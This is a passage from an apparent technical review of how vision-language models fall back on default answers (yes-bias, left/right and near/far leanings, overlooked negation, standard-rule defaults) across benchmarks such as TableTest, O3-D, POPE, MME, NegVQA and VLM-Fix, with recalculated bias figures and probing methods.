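Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, varied the wording much more widely. Their dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-generated images of a table with one object on the left and another on the right, covering every ordered pair of 64 objects. They tested three open models from 2023 and 2024: InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2. When shown each object alone, all three models named at least 96% of the objects correctly, so trouble recognising objects can explain few of their errors on the spatial questions.

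With one wording, the models had to say whether a statement was true or false, and each image was tested with both relations and both object orders. Idefics2 was right 95% of the time, Llama 3.2 86% and InstructBLIP 50%. Together, the three models were right on 88% of the true statements and 66% of the false ones, but InstructBLIP accounts for most of that gap. It called 73% of the true statements true, but also 77% of the false ones. The other two models averaged about 96% on true statements and 88% on false ones, so they leaned toward "true" much less.

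In another wording, the models had to complete a sentence such as "The blender is to the [blank] of the cupcake". The correct word is "left" when the sentence begins with the left-hand object and "right" when it begins with the right-hand one.

| Model | Correct word is "left" | Correct word is "right" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 92% | 12% | 52% |
| Idefics2 | 76% | 93% | 84% |
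| Llama 3.2 | About the same | About the same | 74% |

InstructBLIP evidently filled in "left" almost regardless of the picture, while Idefics2 tended to fill in "right". Khemlani and colleagues gave each model one sentence per image, so the results don't come from true pairs. But if the two halves of the image set are equally hard, InstructBLIP could have passed at most 12% of role-swapped pairs.

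The researchers also replaced each picture with two sentences stating which object was on which side of the table. InstructBLIP then completed 93% of the test sentences correctly. It defaulted to "left" only when it had to get the positions from a picture.

The order of the options mattered in a third wording, "Is the blender to the left of or to the right of the cupcake?" Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 88% to 89% when the correct relation came first and 66% to 70% when it came second. Llama 3.2 did well either way, so the effect came from the other two. Khemlani and colleagues suspected a preference for the first option and tested this by adding an irrelevant one, "inside of", at the start or the end of the list. This changed average accuracy by only about three points, though their text and table disagree about which position gave the higher score. A preference for the first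 option in any list would have lowered accuracy sharply when "inside of" came first, so the preference seems to have depended on having just two options.

Two of the wordings form a reversed pair. Both show the models four statements, two of them correct, but the first asks for a correct statement and the second for one that does *not* hold. Llama 3.2 fell from 86% on the first task to 44% on the second, and Idefics2 from 84% to 43%. A model that always overlooked "not" would have scored about 15% on the second task, and guessing would have scored 50%. Both models scored between these figures, so they may have overlooked "not" some of the time. Both scored at least 85% on the second task when given written descriptions instead of pictures.

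TableTest can't show that any model compared the two objects. One object is always left of the midline and the other is always right of it, so a model could answer every question correctly by reporting only which half of the picture an object is in.

### Newer models on left and right

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and then on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly. A version of BLIP that nearly matched humans on VQA v2 scored only 56% on their tests. Open models have since improved a great deal on simple scenes.

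*Lost in Space?* (2026) reports scores for newer models on two of those tests. What'sUp uses the staged photographs and offers four options, so guessing scores 25%. COCO-spatial uses everyday photographs.

| Model | What'sUp | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (the better of two matching methods on each test) | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.9% | 92.5% |
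| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4% | 87.2% |

A score of 99.4% on a balanced set with four options rules out a constant answer, which would score about 25%. On the everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B still misses about one question in eight, so a constant answer could explain some of its errors there.

A role swap can show what kind of errors remain. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. It took the questions about left and right or up and down that the models had answered wrongly, and swapped the objects in them. Between 64% and 93% of the wrong answers stayed the same. So default-like behaviour can persist in models with high scores, but if a model is right 95% of the time, it affects at most one question in 20.

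Some of these errors come from a bias towards one word. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tends to answer "left", gave the same answer when shown a blank image for 93.2% of the left–right questions it got wrong and 62.5% of those it got right. InternVL3-2B's wrong answers were no more likely than its correct ones to match its answer to a blank image. Its repeated answers must depend on the particular picture or objects, so a no-image control would not detect them.

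### Near and far

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, July 2026) introduced O3-D, a much larger test of depth. Each scene has five similar objects. One of them, the target, is nearer or farther than the rest and also larger or smaller, and the researchers chose a camera position from which all five look alike. They then added clues to depth one or two at a time, for example by raising the camera so that farther objects appear higher, or by letting near objects cast shadows on far ones. O3-D contains about 37,000 images and 147,000 image–question pairs.

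The researchers tested 12 models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, none of which was a leading model by the time the test came out. Overall accuracy ranged from 47% to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers made the models choose between two answers because, in early trials, the models almost always chose "not sure" when it was an option. Forcing a choice is a good way to reveal a default answer, but some of these models might have declined to answer if they could.

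Some of the images are very hard, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that the models detected nothing in them. Depth Anything V2, a specialised depth-estimation model, scored only 47% when the sole clue was one object partly hiding another, even though the researchers gave it the objects' locations. When the clue was height in the picture, it scored 99% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 72%, well above guessing. On 171 ordinary photographs with several clues, the 12 models averaged 61% and Depth Anything V2 scored 94%.

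Liu and colleagues measure a default toward one direction with the near-far bias:

bias = accuracy on far targets − accuracy on near targets.

A model that always answers "far" gets 1, and a model that always answers "near" gets −1. Near and far targets are equally common, so the bias also gives the share of replies that are "far":

share of "far" replies = (1 + bias) / 2.

The 12 models' scores ranged from about −0.7 to 0.2, meaning they answered "far" between 15% and 60% of the time. Most leaned toward "near", with BLIP-2, Phi-3.5 and GPT-4.1-mini leaning furthest. Making the clues stronger didn't reliably reduce the bias, although it did for Depth Anything V2.

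The researchers calculated the paper's human figure of −0.428, or 29% "far", from an older dataset of web photographs rather than by giving people the O3-D test. People in that dataset tended to judge points near the centre as closer, and the researchers consider the figure comparable because O3-D's target is always near the centre. But in ordinary photographs the thing in the middle often is closer, so the figure may reflect correct judgments rather than a default. It suggests where a preference for "near" might come from, but it isn't a standard for judging the models.

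### When one default offsets another

O3-D's most useful result comes from changing the question. Some questions asked whether the target was closer or farther than the other objects, while others asked whether it was behind them, so that "yes" meant far. The table shows accuracy on far targets for seven models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Both directions offered | "Is it behind?" | Change |
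|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.04 | 0.68 | +0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.32 | 0.85 | +0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.38 | 0.90 | +0.52 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.37 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.38 | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.36 | 0.59 | +0.22 |

When the question offered both "near" and "far", the average model was right about only 36% of the far targets because it leaned toward "near". In the yes/no version, the average rose to 59%, probably because a preference for "yes" pushed the models toward "far" and offset that lean, rather than because they saw depth better.

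InternVL2.5 looks almost unbiased at 0.54 on the yes/no questions, but its preferences for "yes" and "near" push its answers in opposite directions. Asking "Is it in front?" would make them push in the same direction. If the two effects add, the average model's preference for "yes" shifts its accuracy by 0.22, so its accuracy on far targets would drop to about 0.36 − 0.22 = 0.14 on that question. Averaging the two yes/no versions would then give 0.36 again, because the preference for "yes" cancels out and leaves only the preference for "near". Liu and colleagues used only the "behind" version for this comparison.

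A single bias score for each model hides how much its accuracy depends on the wording of the question. The paper lists Qwen2-VL as leaning toward "far" and Phi-3.5 as one of the models that leaned most toward "near". Yet both models correctly answered about 35% to 38% of questions with far targets when the question offered both directions, and about 90% when "yes" meant far. Any overall score therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the tester includes.

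Some of the change may come from wording. The questions that offered both directions used several word pairs, including "closer" and "farther" or "before" and "after", and the choice of words affected the answers even more than the switch to yes/no did. The order of the options is a less likely cause. VILA1.5 mostly picked whichever option came first, yet its accuracy on far targets rose only from 0.45 to 0.51.

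The two commercial models changed little, so their yes-bias on this task was small. They still leaned toward "near" in both formats. Worked examples with reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 54% to 60% and Gemini's from 47% to 51%, but didn't help the three open models tested.

### Depth in the leading models of 2026

The evidence on current leading models points to a different fault. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) showed rendered scenes to three models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, at low reasoning effort. The scenes cover five spatial relations, each with a clue in the flat picture that is right for exactly half of the statements. The models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the clue was right than when it was wrong.

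A constant answer wouldn't produce that gap if true statements were equally common in both halves. The models used the picture, but they relied on its flat layout when the question was about the three-dimensional scene. When Dan gave them the objects' positions on the ground and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. So they could reason about the positions once they had them, but had trouble working them out from the picture.

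The 18-to-37-point range somewhat overstates the effect because, for two of the relations, the statements with a misleading clue were also more likely to be borderline or to involve hidden objects. Without those relations, the gap was 7 to 29 points.

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models from five families on judging which of two objects was closer, and found the same pattern. Accuracy dropped sharply when an object's size or height in the picture suggested the wrong answer, both in rendered scenes and in real photographs with measured depth.

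Neither study used reversed questions, which would help distinguish this fault from a default answer. When height is misleading, a model that relies on it should get both the original question and its reverse wrong, while a model that gives a default answer should get one of them right.

Models don't always rely on such a clue too much. On the depth questions of CV-Bench, a benchmark of everyday photographs, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated the higher object as the farther one 84.9% of the time, which is also how often the higher object really was farther. The model still made mistakes on the exceptions because it couldn't always tell which pictures were exceptions.

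### Forward and backward

A tester can reverse time by playing a video backward. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) showed models short clips, each once forward and once in reverse, and asked whether each ran forward (F) or backward (B). The clips came from an earlier experiment in which ten people had judged 360 everyday scenes. People leaned toward "forward" too, misjudging 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. Matta and colleagues removed repetitive movements, which look natural both ways, and kept clips on which people largely agreed. The resulting benchmark, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, has 212 clips, or 424 videos counting both directions.

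The published scores are overall accuracy and an F1 score for each direction, which combines how many clips of that direction the model caught with how often it was right when it named that direction. Let *a* be the share of forward clips that the model gets right and *b* the share of reversed clips. Then

accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2

F1 for forward = 2*a* / (2 + *a* − *b*)

share of clips called "forward" = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2.

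Solving the first two equations gives approximate values for *a* and *b*. For GPT-4o, substituting these into the third equation gives 87%, which matches the figure Matta and colleagues report.

| | Accuracy | Forward clips right | Reversed clips right | Called "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | 98% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (low reasoning effort) | 61.1% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
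| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 56.1% | 96% | 16% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 90% | 16% | 87% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 52.1% | 22% | 83% | 20% |

QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, labeled every clip as playing forward. Cosmos-Reason1-7B tended to label clips as playing backward, probably because its training included many reversed clips. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

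GPT-4.1 was more accurate than GPT-5, but part of GPT-5's low score comes from its preference for answering "forward". GPT-5's sensitivity, *d*′, is about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4.1. With 212 clips in each direction, this difference could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that either model was better at telling the directions apart.

Matta and colleagues conclude that more reasoning strengthens the bias. The recovered figures support this for GPT-5 but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 called 86% of clips forward at low reasoning effort, 90% at medium and 91% at high. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68% or 69% throughout, while its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.7%.

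The effect was larger in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that doesn't reason unless prompted to. It called 68% of the clips forward when simply asked, 89% after seeing two solved examples, and 98% or 99% when the examples included written reasoning. For one clip played backward, the model correctly described an arm-wrestling match, reasoned about how such matches normally go, and decided that the clip followed that course. Written reasoning made the model rely more on its expectations without improving its perception of the motion.

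GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% with four frames per second and 60.6% with all 30, so missing frames don't explain the poor scores. Qwen2-VL-7B called every clip forward before it was trained on 3,000 labelled clips, half of them reversed. Training removed this default, and the model then called about 56% of the clips forward, but its accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.4%.

Answers were even more uniform on AoTBench, a second benchmark from 2025. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) asked models whether each of 613 videos from two collections was playing forward or backward. Nearly all the open models gave the same answer whatever the video, and scored 50.0% on one collection and 51.6% on the other. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.4% and 52.8%.

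The same models did better when the question didn't mention playback. Xue and colleagues also showed videos whose meaning changes in reverse, such as someone placing cheese on a board or picking it up, and asked which of two captions fitted. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had scored 50.0% and 51.6% on playback direction, chose the right caption 66.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 69.5% of the time. This suggests the models had some information about the order of events that their answers to the playback question didn't reflect. A preference for the more familiar event could also have raised the caption scores if that event was more often correct.

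### What asking both ways would add

Both video benchmarks reverse the clip and keep the question the same, which is a form of image reversal. Pair accuracy, the share of clips answered correctly in both directions, would therefore expose a model that always answers "forward". Matta and colleagues don't report pair accuracy, but the recovered figures put bounds on it. It is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, which gives between 12% and 16% for GPT-5 and between about 78% and 81% for people.

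Reversing only the clip can't show why a model answers "forward". The model might be biased toward the letter F, or toward the first option, since F always comes before B in the prompt. It might also rely on a content prior, because nearly all the video people watch plays forward. That prior is sensible outside the test, and although the prompt describes both directions as possible, it doesn't specify that half the clips are reversed.

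Asking "Is this clip playing forward?" and "Is this clip playing backward?" about both versions would help separate these explanations. A model that defaults to "forward" would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second for both versions, while a model biased toward "yes" would answer "yes" all four times. The researchers could test for a preference for F or for the first option by swapping the letters' meanings and the order in which they appear.

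When Xue and colleagues asked one model to describe a clip and its reverse in its own words, it wrote both times that someone was "unwrapping" an object. The model seems to have described the usual event instead of the one on screen.

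## What the tests find on yes/no questions, negation and inverted rules

The best-documented default answer is "yes" when a model is asked whether something is in the picture. A model with this yes-bias reports objects that aren't there, an error researchers call object hallucination.

### Asking about objects that aren't there

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The main version has 500 photographs, with six questions about each. Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about objects that are absent, so a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them right for every photograph. The questions aren't exact reversals of each other, because each is about a different object.

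The researchers chose some absent objects at random, some because they were common across the whole collection ("popular"), and some because they often appear alongside the objects in the photograph ("adversarial"), as a keyboard does with a laptop. The table shows how often five early models answered "yes". The last three columns are calculated from the published scores. The rate for absent objects is twice the overall yes-rate minus the rate for present objects.

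| Model | Object present | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 100% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| LLaVA | 100% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 83% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 16% | 31% | 45% |

MultiModal-GPT always gave the same answer, and LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl almost always did. InstructBLIP's errors depended on the object. It wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of absent objects chosen at random but 45% of those that usually accompany what is in the photograph. A model that always answered "yes" would be wrong equally often on both sets, so the difference points to a content prior about which objects go together.

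LLaVA did much better when it described the photographs. Depending on the prompt, between 11% and 19% of the objects it mentioned were absent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a description can leave out objects that a yes/no question would cover. Even so, the difference suggests that much of LLaVA's bias came from the yes/no format.

POPE's main score, F1, hides this bias. It combines the share of "yes" replies that are right with the share of present objects that the model reports. A model that always says "yes" gets 66.7%, random guessing gets 50% and a model that always says "no" gets 0%. In a version where software labelled the objects, LLaVA had a higher F1 than MiniGPT-4 on the adversarial questions (66.4% to 62.7%) but lower accuracy (49.8% to 61.9%).

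Researchers still use POPE, and *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives accuracy and F1 as its measures. On a balanced test, a reader can recover the yes-rate from these two scores. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is how often the model says "yes" when the object is present, then

*H* = F1 × (1 − *A*) / (1 − F1)

yes-rate = *H* + ½ − *A*.

### Pairing the questions or the pictures

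*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions for every picture, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". Its 14 subtasks range from counting objects to translating text. The score for each subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus "accuracy+", the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct, for a maximum of 200. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 and random guessing scores 75, so this total penalises a default answer, unlike F1.

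One of the 30 models, PandaGPT, scored exactly 50% for accuracy and 0% for pair accuracy on five subtasks with a total of 130 pictures. It must have got one of the two questions right for every picture, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both. Random guessing would have got both right for about 32 pictures.

The subtask on objects' positions has 30 pictures. The table recovers the outcomes from the published scores.

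| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPHINX | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| LLaVA | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| InstructBLIP | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| PandaGPT | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got both questions right for 28 of 30 pictures when the questions were about whether an object was present, but for only nine of 30 when they were about position. It got one question right for each of the other 21, which suggests that it gave the same answer to both when unsure. Refusals could also contribute, because they count as wrong answers. GPT-4V scored 0% on questions naming celebrities, almost certainly because it refused to answer, since giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%.

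In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the image instead of the question. They edited 181 images by hand, for example by flipping them or altering an object. A model passed only if it answered the question correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V passed 31.42% of the time, and no other model reached 16%. A model guessing at random would pass 25% of the time with two versions, and less often with more.

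Guan and colleagues measured yes-bias in two ways. The first is the yes-rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The second is the share of wrong answers that are "yes". The 200-pair example from the scoring section would score +0.25 on the first measure and 86% on the second (120 of 140 errors). They describe a model as more biased when the first measure approaches 1 or −1, but if half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" only reaches +0.5.

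### Which way models lean

LLaVA-1.5-7B, the successor to the LLaVA model in the POPE table, still had a strong yes-bias when Chan and colleagues tested it in 2026. It answered "yes" 92% of the time on SugarCrepe and more than 90% of the time on HallusionBench and on Winoground, whose paired captions differ only in word order. About half the correct answers were "yes". The model is old, but researchers still test remedies on it. *Beyond Logits* (2026), for example, reports MME results for LLaVA-1.5.

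*VaPR* (2025) found that newer open models (versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL) also favoured "yes" on NaturalBench. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced this bias and then reversed it, so that the models said "no" more often than "yes". The shift was largest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The paper attributes the shift to better perception and reasoning, but favouring "no" is also a bias when the correct answers are balanced. Only a rise in the number of fully correct groups would show that the models were using the pictures better.

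The depth test O3-D also found a model that leaned toward "no". Most of the 12 models favoured "yes", but Liu and colleagues name DeepSeek-VL and PaliGemma2 as exceptions and suggest that training to reduce a yes-bias may have gone too far. The supplementary results support only the DeepSeek-VL exception. In the yes/no version, where "yes" meant far, DeepSeek-VL's accuracy on far targets fell by 26 points, while PaliGemma2's barely changed, rising by 2.

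Liu and colleagues didn't test the over-correction explanation. The results for VaPR show that training can push a model past the neutral point, but not that this happened to DeepSeek-VL.

A test with more absent objects than present ones favors models that tend to answer "no". *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a new set of 9,000 questions covering one present and three absent objects per image. A model that always answers "no" would score 75% on the new set and 50% on POPE.

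The same arithmetic applies in medicine, where most findings are absent from most scans. Suppose a finding appears in 5 of 100 X-rays. A model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses all five cases. A model that always answers "yes" catches all five but raises 95 false alarms. Asking about one finding that is present and one that is absent in the same X-ray would expose both defaults. The tester must confirm that the second finding is absent, because a radiologist's report may not mention every finding. Swapping left for right in the question doesn't guarantee an absent finding either, since a patient can have fluid around both lungs.

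### Negated questions

NegVQA tests whether models handle a "not" in the question. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 open models from 2023 and 2024 on its negated two-option questions and on the originals. Average accuracy was 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen2-VL-72B the best model, with 72.7% on the negated questions, but their detailed results show 74.5% for Molmo-72B.

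People answered 89 of 100 negated questions correctly. Nine errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge and two from faulty questions, so the negation itself seems to have caused little trouble.

A model can fail a negated question because it falls back on a default answer or because it overlooks the "not", and these two faults produce different scores. A model that always picks option A gets about half of the original questions and half of the negated ones right, if the correct options are evenly placed. A model that overlooks the "not" answers the original question. Since the negation swaps the correct and wrong options, this model gets the negated question wrong whenever it would have gotten the original right.

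Let *o* be a model's accuracy on the original questions and *m* the share of negated questions in which it overlooks "not". If it handles the rest as well as the originals, its accuracy on the negated questions is

*n* = (1 − *m*)*o* + *m*(1 − *o*),

which gives

*m* = (*o* − *n*) / (2*o* − 1).

The last column of the table gives this estimate of *m*, assuming that overlooking "not" explains the whole drop.

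| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Implied share of "not"s overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 79% |
| Molmo-7B-O | 81.3% | 38.6% | 68% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 42% |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
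| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 75.0% | 37.2% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 79.8% | 41.9% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 70% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 67.0% | 35.2% | 94% |

Scores well below 50%, such as Molmo-1B's 32.2%, are good evidence that a model overlooked "not", because neither guessing nor always choosing the same letter would score that low. Scores above 50% are ambiguous. Qwen2-VL-72B's 72.7% could come from overlooking "not" 23% of the time, or from noticing every "not" and guessing on 46% of the negated questions.

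The formula does not hold for the smaller InstructBLIP, which scored 55.3% on the original questions and 28.9% on the negated ones. If it had only overlooked every "not", it would have scored 44.7% on the negated questions, so it must have had some other problem as well, perhaps giving replies that matched neither option.

### Telling a default from an overlooked "not"

A yes/no question and its negation can't show on their own whether a model favours "yes" or overlooks the negation. If a cup is to the left of a plate, either fault could lead the model to answer "yes" to both "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is it false that the cup is left of the plate?"

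The extra question to ask is "Is the cup right of the plate?", which has no negation and whose correct answer is "no".

| Model | Cup left? | False that cup is left? | Cup right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the answer and processes the negation | Yes | No | No |
| Always says "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the answer but overlooks the negation | Yes | Yes | No |

For multiple-choice questions with two options, the tester can swap the options. A model that defaults to option A still chooses A after the swap, while one that overlooks "not" chooses the same wrong answer under its new letter.

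### Negation and model size

Zhang and colleagues report a hint of a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions first falls and then rises as models get larger. They suggest that accuracy falls because models that overlook "not" get more negated questions wrong as they get better at answering the original ones, and that it rises once models are large enough to process the negation reliably.

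By the formula, if *m* stays the same while *o* rises by one point, *n* changes by 1 − 2*m* points. Better performance on the original questions therefore lowers the negated score only if the model overlooks more than half of the "not"s.

The results fit this explanation poorly. Cambrian's accuracy on the negated questions does follow a U shape, falling from 55.7% to 50.3% between the 8B and 13B versions and then rising to 59.9%. But its accuracy on the original questions barely changed between 8B and 13B, so improvement on those questions can't explain the fall. LLaVA-1.5 dropped by 7.6 points on the negated questions while gaining only one point on the originals. In both cases, the larger model seems to be worse at handling the negation itself.

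In other model families, accuracy doesn't follow a U-shaped curve as size increases. Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL improved with every increase in size. VILA1.5 rose, fell and rose again, scoring 39.6%, 56.7%, 51.4% and 73.2% on the general questions. Size can't explain the gap between two versions of Molmo with 7 billion parameters, which scored 38.6% and 55.3%.

Training data may matter more. Zhang and colleagues found the word "not" in only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, and suggest adding more examples with negation.

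### The same board under opposite rules

A model can also process every word of a question and still answer as if the question had its usual meaning. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested this with VLM-Fix, a set of finished boards from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, with 300 boards for each game and no draws.

The prompt states either the standard rule or its inverse. In tic-tac-toe, for example, three in a row loses under the inverse rule. The model then has to name the winner or the loser. The prompts never name the game, which makes the usual rules a little less obvious.

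Each player wins half the boards, so a model that always names the same player scores 50% under both rules. A model that reads the boards perfectly but always applies the standard rule scores 100% under that rule and 0% under the inverse. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models on several versions of the test.

| Version | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 |
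| Unfamiliar symbols for the players | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| Neutral names for the outcomes | 65.4% | 63.1% | 2.3 |
| The same names, defined as good and bad | 66.2% | 53.5% | 12.7 |
| Question about the board itself | 71.0% | 68.8% | 2.2 |
| Board typed as text, with no image | 69.2% | 58.6% | 10.6 |

Alam made the names neutral by replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words. A prompt might state that the player with fewer pieces is "KAP" and the other is "POM", and then ask which player is KAP. Using made-up words nearly closed the gap. When Alam added that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap returned, although the rule and the board were the same.

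The models seem to have treated the usual winning pattern as good and named the player who had it as the winner, whatever the prompt said. Misreading the boards can't explain the gap between the two rules, because a model that misread them would do badly under both, and renaming the outcomes wouldn't help it. The gap also appeared when the models received the board as text.

This differs from a default answer because the model's reply still changes with the board. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the clearest example. When it reasoned step by step about Reversi, it scored 85.8% under the standard rule and 20.7% under the inverse. With neutral names it scored 86.0% and 84.4%, so it could usually tell which player had more pieces. With the good and bad definitions added, its score under the inverse rule fell to 29.4%.

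Many models still had trouble seeing the board or working out the result from it. When Alam asked directly about the board, such as who had more pieces, scores averaged only about 70%. On the ordinary Connect Four questions, scores were 57.3% and 52.9%, not far above guessing. These difficulties can explain errors that occur under both rules, while the default reading explains the extra errors under the inverse rule.

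Thirteen of the 14 models did worse under the inverse rule when they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 66.8% to 71.7%. When they could reason step by step, both models scored between 95% and 100% on every game under either rule. Newer models have since replaced both, but their results show that a model can overcome a default reading by working through the rule before answering. For the group as a whole, reasoning narrowed the gap between the two rules only from 14.6 points to 10.9.

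Alam also tried unfamiliar wording on the altered pictures from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, such as animals with an extra leg. The prompt asked the models to report each visible leg as one "ITEM" instead of asking for the number of legs. Across four kinds of picture, this raised average accuracy from 11.6% to 15.0%. Turning the pictures upside down as well raised it to 20.7% and reduced the share of answers that gave the usual number from 76.7% to 58.9%. Most answers still followed the content prior, so unfamiliar wording weakened it far less than neutral names had weakened the default reading of the rules.

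## Tracing a default answer to its cause and correcting it

A model that answers "yes" to both "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the cup right of the plate?" may still have registered where the cup is. The language model may have received the positions but failed to connect them to the question, for example by losing track of which object the question was about. Or it may have worked out the relation, but a bias toward "yes" overrode it at the answer stage. It is also possible that the vision encoder never encoded the positions.

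| Place of failure | What goes wrong | Test | Result that points here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The encoder's output is the same wherever the cup stands | Try to read the positions from that output | Even a well-trained reader only guesses |
| Binding | The positions are available, but the model attaches the relation to the wrong object | Strengthen the signal for which object is which | Failed pairs recover |
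| Answering | The evidence favours the right answer, but the reply doesn't follow it | Compare the probabilities of "yes" across the pair, or move the cut-off | Correct answers appear with no change to what the model sees |

One model can have all of these faults. Most of the tests need access to the numbers inside the model, so the evidence comes from open models, usually small ones.

### Reading what the encoder passes on

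Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every image patch and word. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a fact from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the fact.

The clearest case of information that is available to a model but missing from its answers comes from BedBench, the benchmark of objects built from coloured cubes. One task asks for the number of cubes of each colour, and an answer is correct only if every number is right. People answer correctly for 93.3% of objects and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0%. A probe that read the same converted image patches that Qwen's language model receives recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects.

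The probe had an advantage because, unlike the model, it had been trained on 800 labelled objects. The researchers therefore also trained Qwen's language model on those objects, without changing the encoder or projector. The model's accuracy rose to 68.6%, so the encoder was already supplying enough information for most objects.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers' first probes averaged the activations of all the patches and were trained on only 100 objects. They recovered the exact counts at most 3.5% of the time, which would have suggested that the encoder was at fault. The later probes could weight individual patches, and they were still improving as the training set grew from 200 objects to 800.

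Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To apply the method to a reversed pair, a tester would train a probe to identify which object is on the left, then run it on the pictures where the model failed the pair.

### Moving the objects without changing the picture

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* does this with the position code, the numbers that give the vision encoder each patch's row and column. The researchers left every pixel unchanged but gave each patch the column number of its mirror-image position. They then looked at questions the model had answered correctly for both the original photograph and a flipped copy.

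Across four small models, mirroring the encoder's position code changed 83.3% to 95.4% of left–right answers but at most 7.8% of up–down answers. Mirroring the language model's own position numbers for the patches changed at most 2.8% of left–right answers. So when these models get left and right correct, they depend heavily on the encoder's position code.

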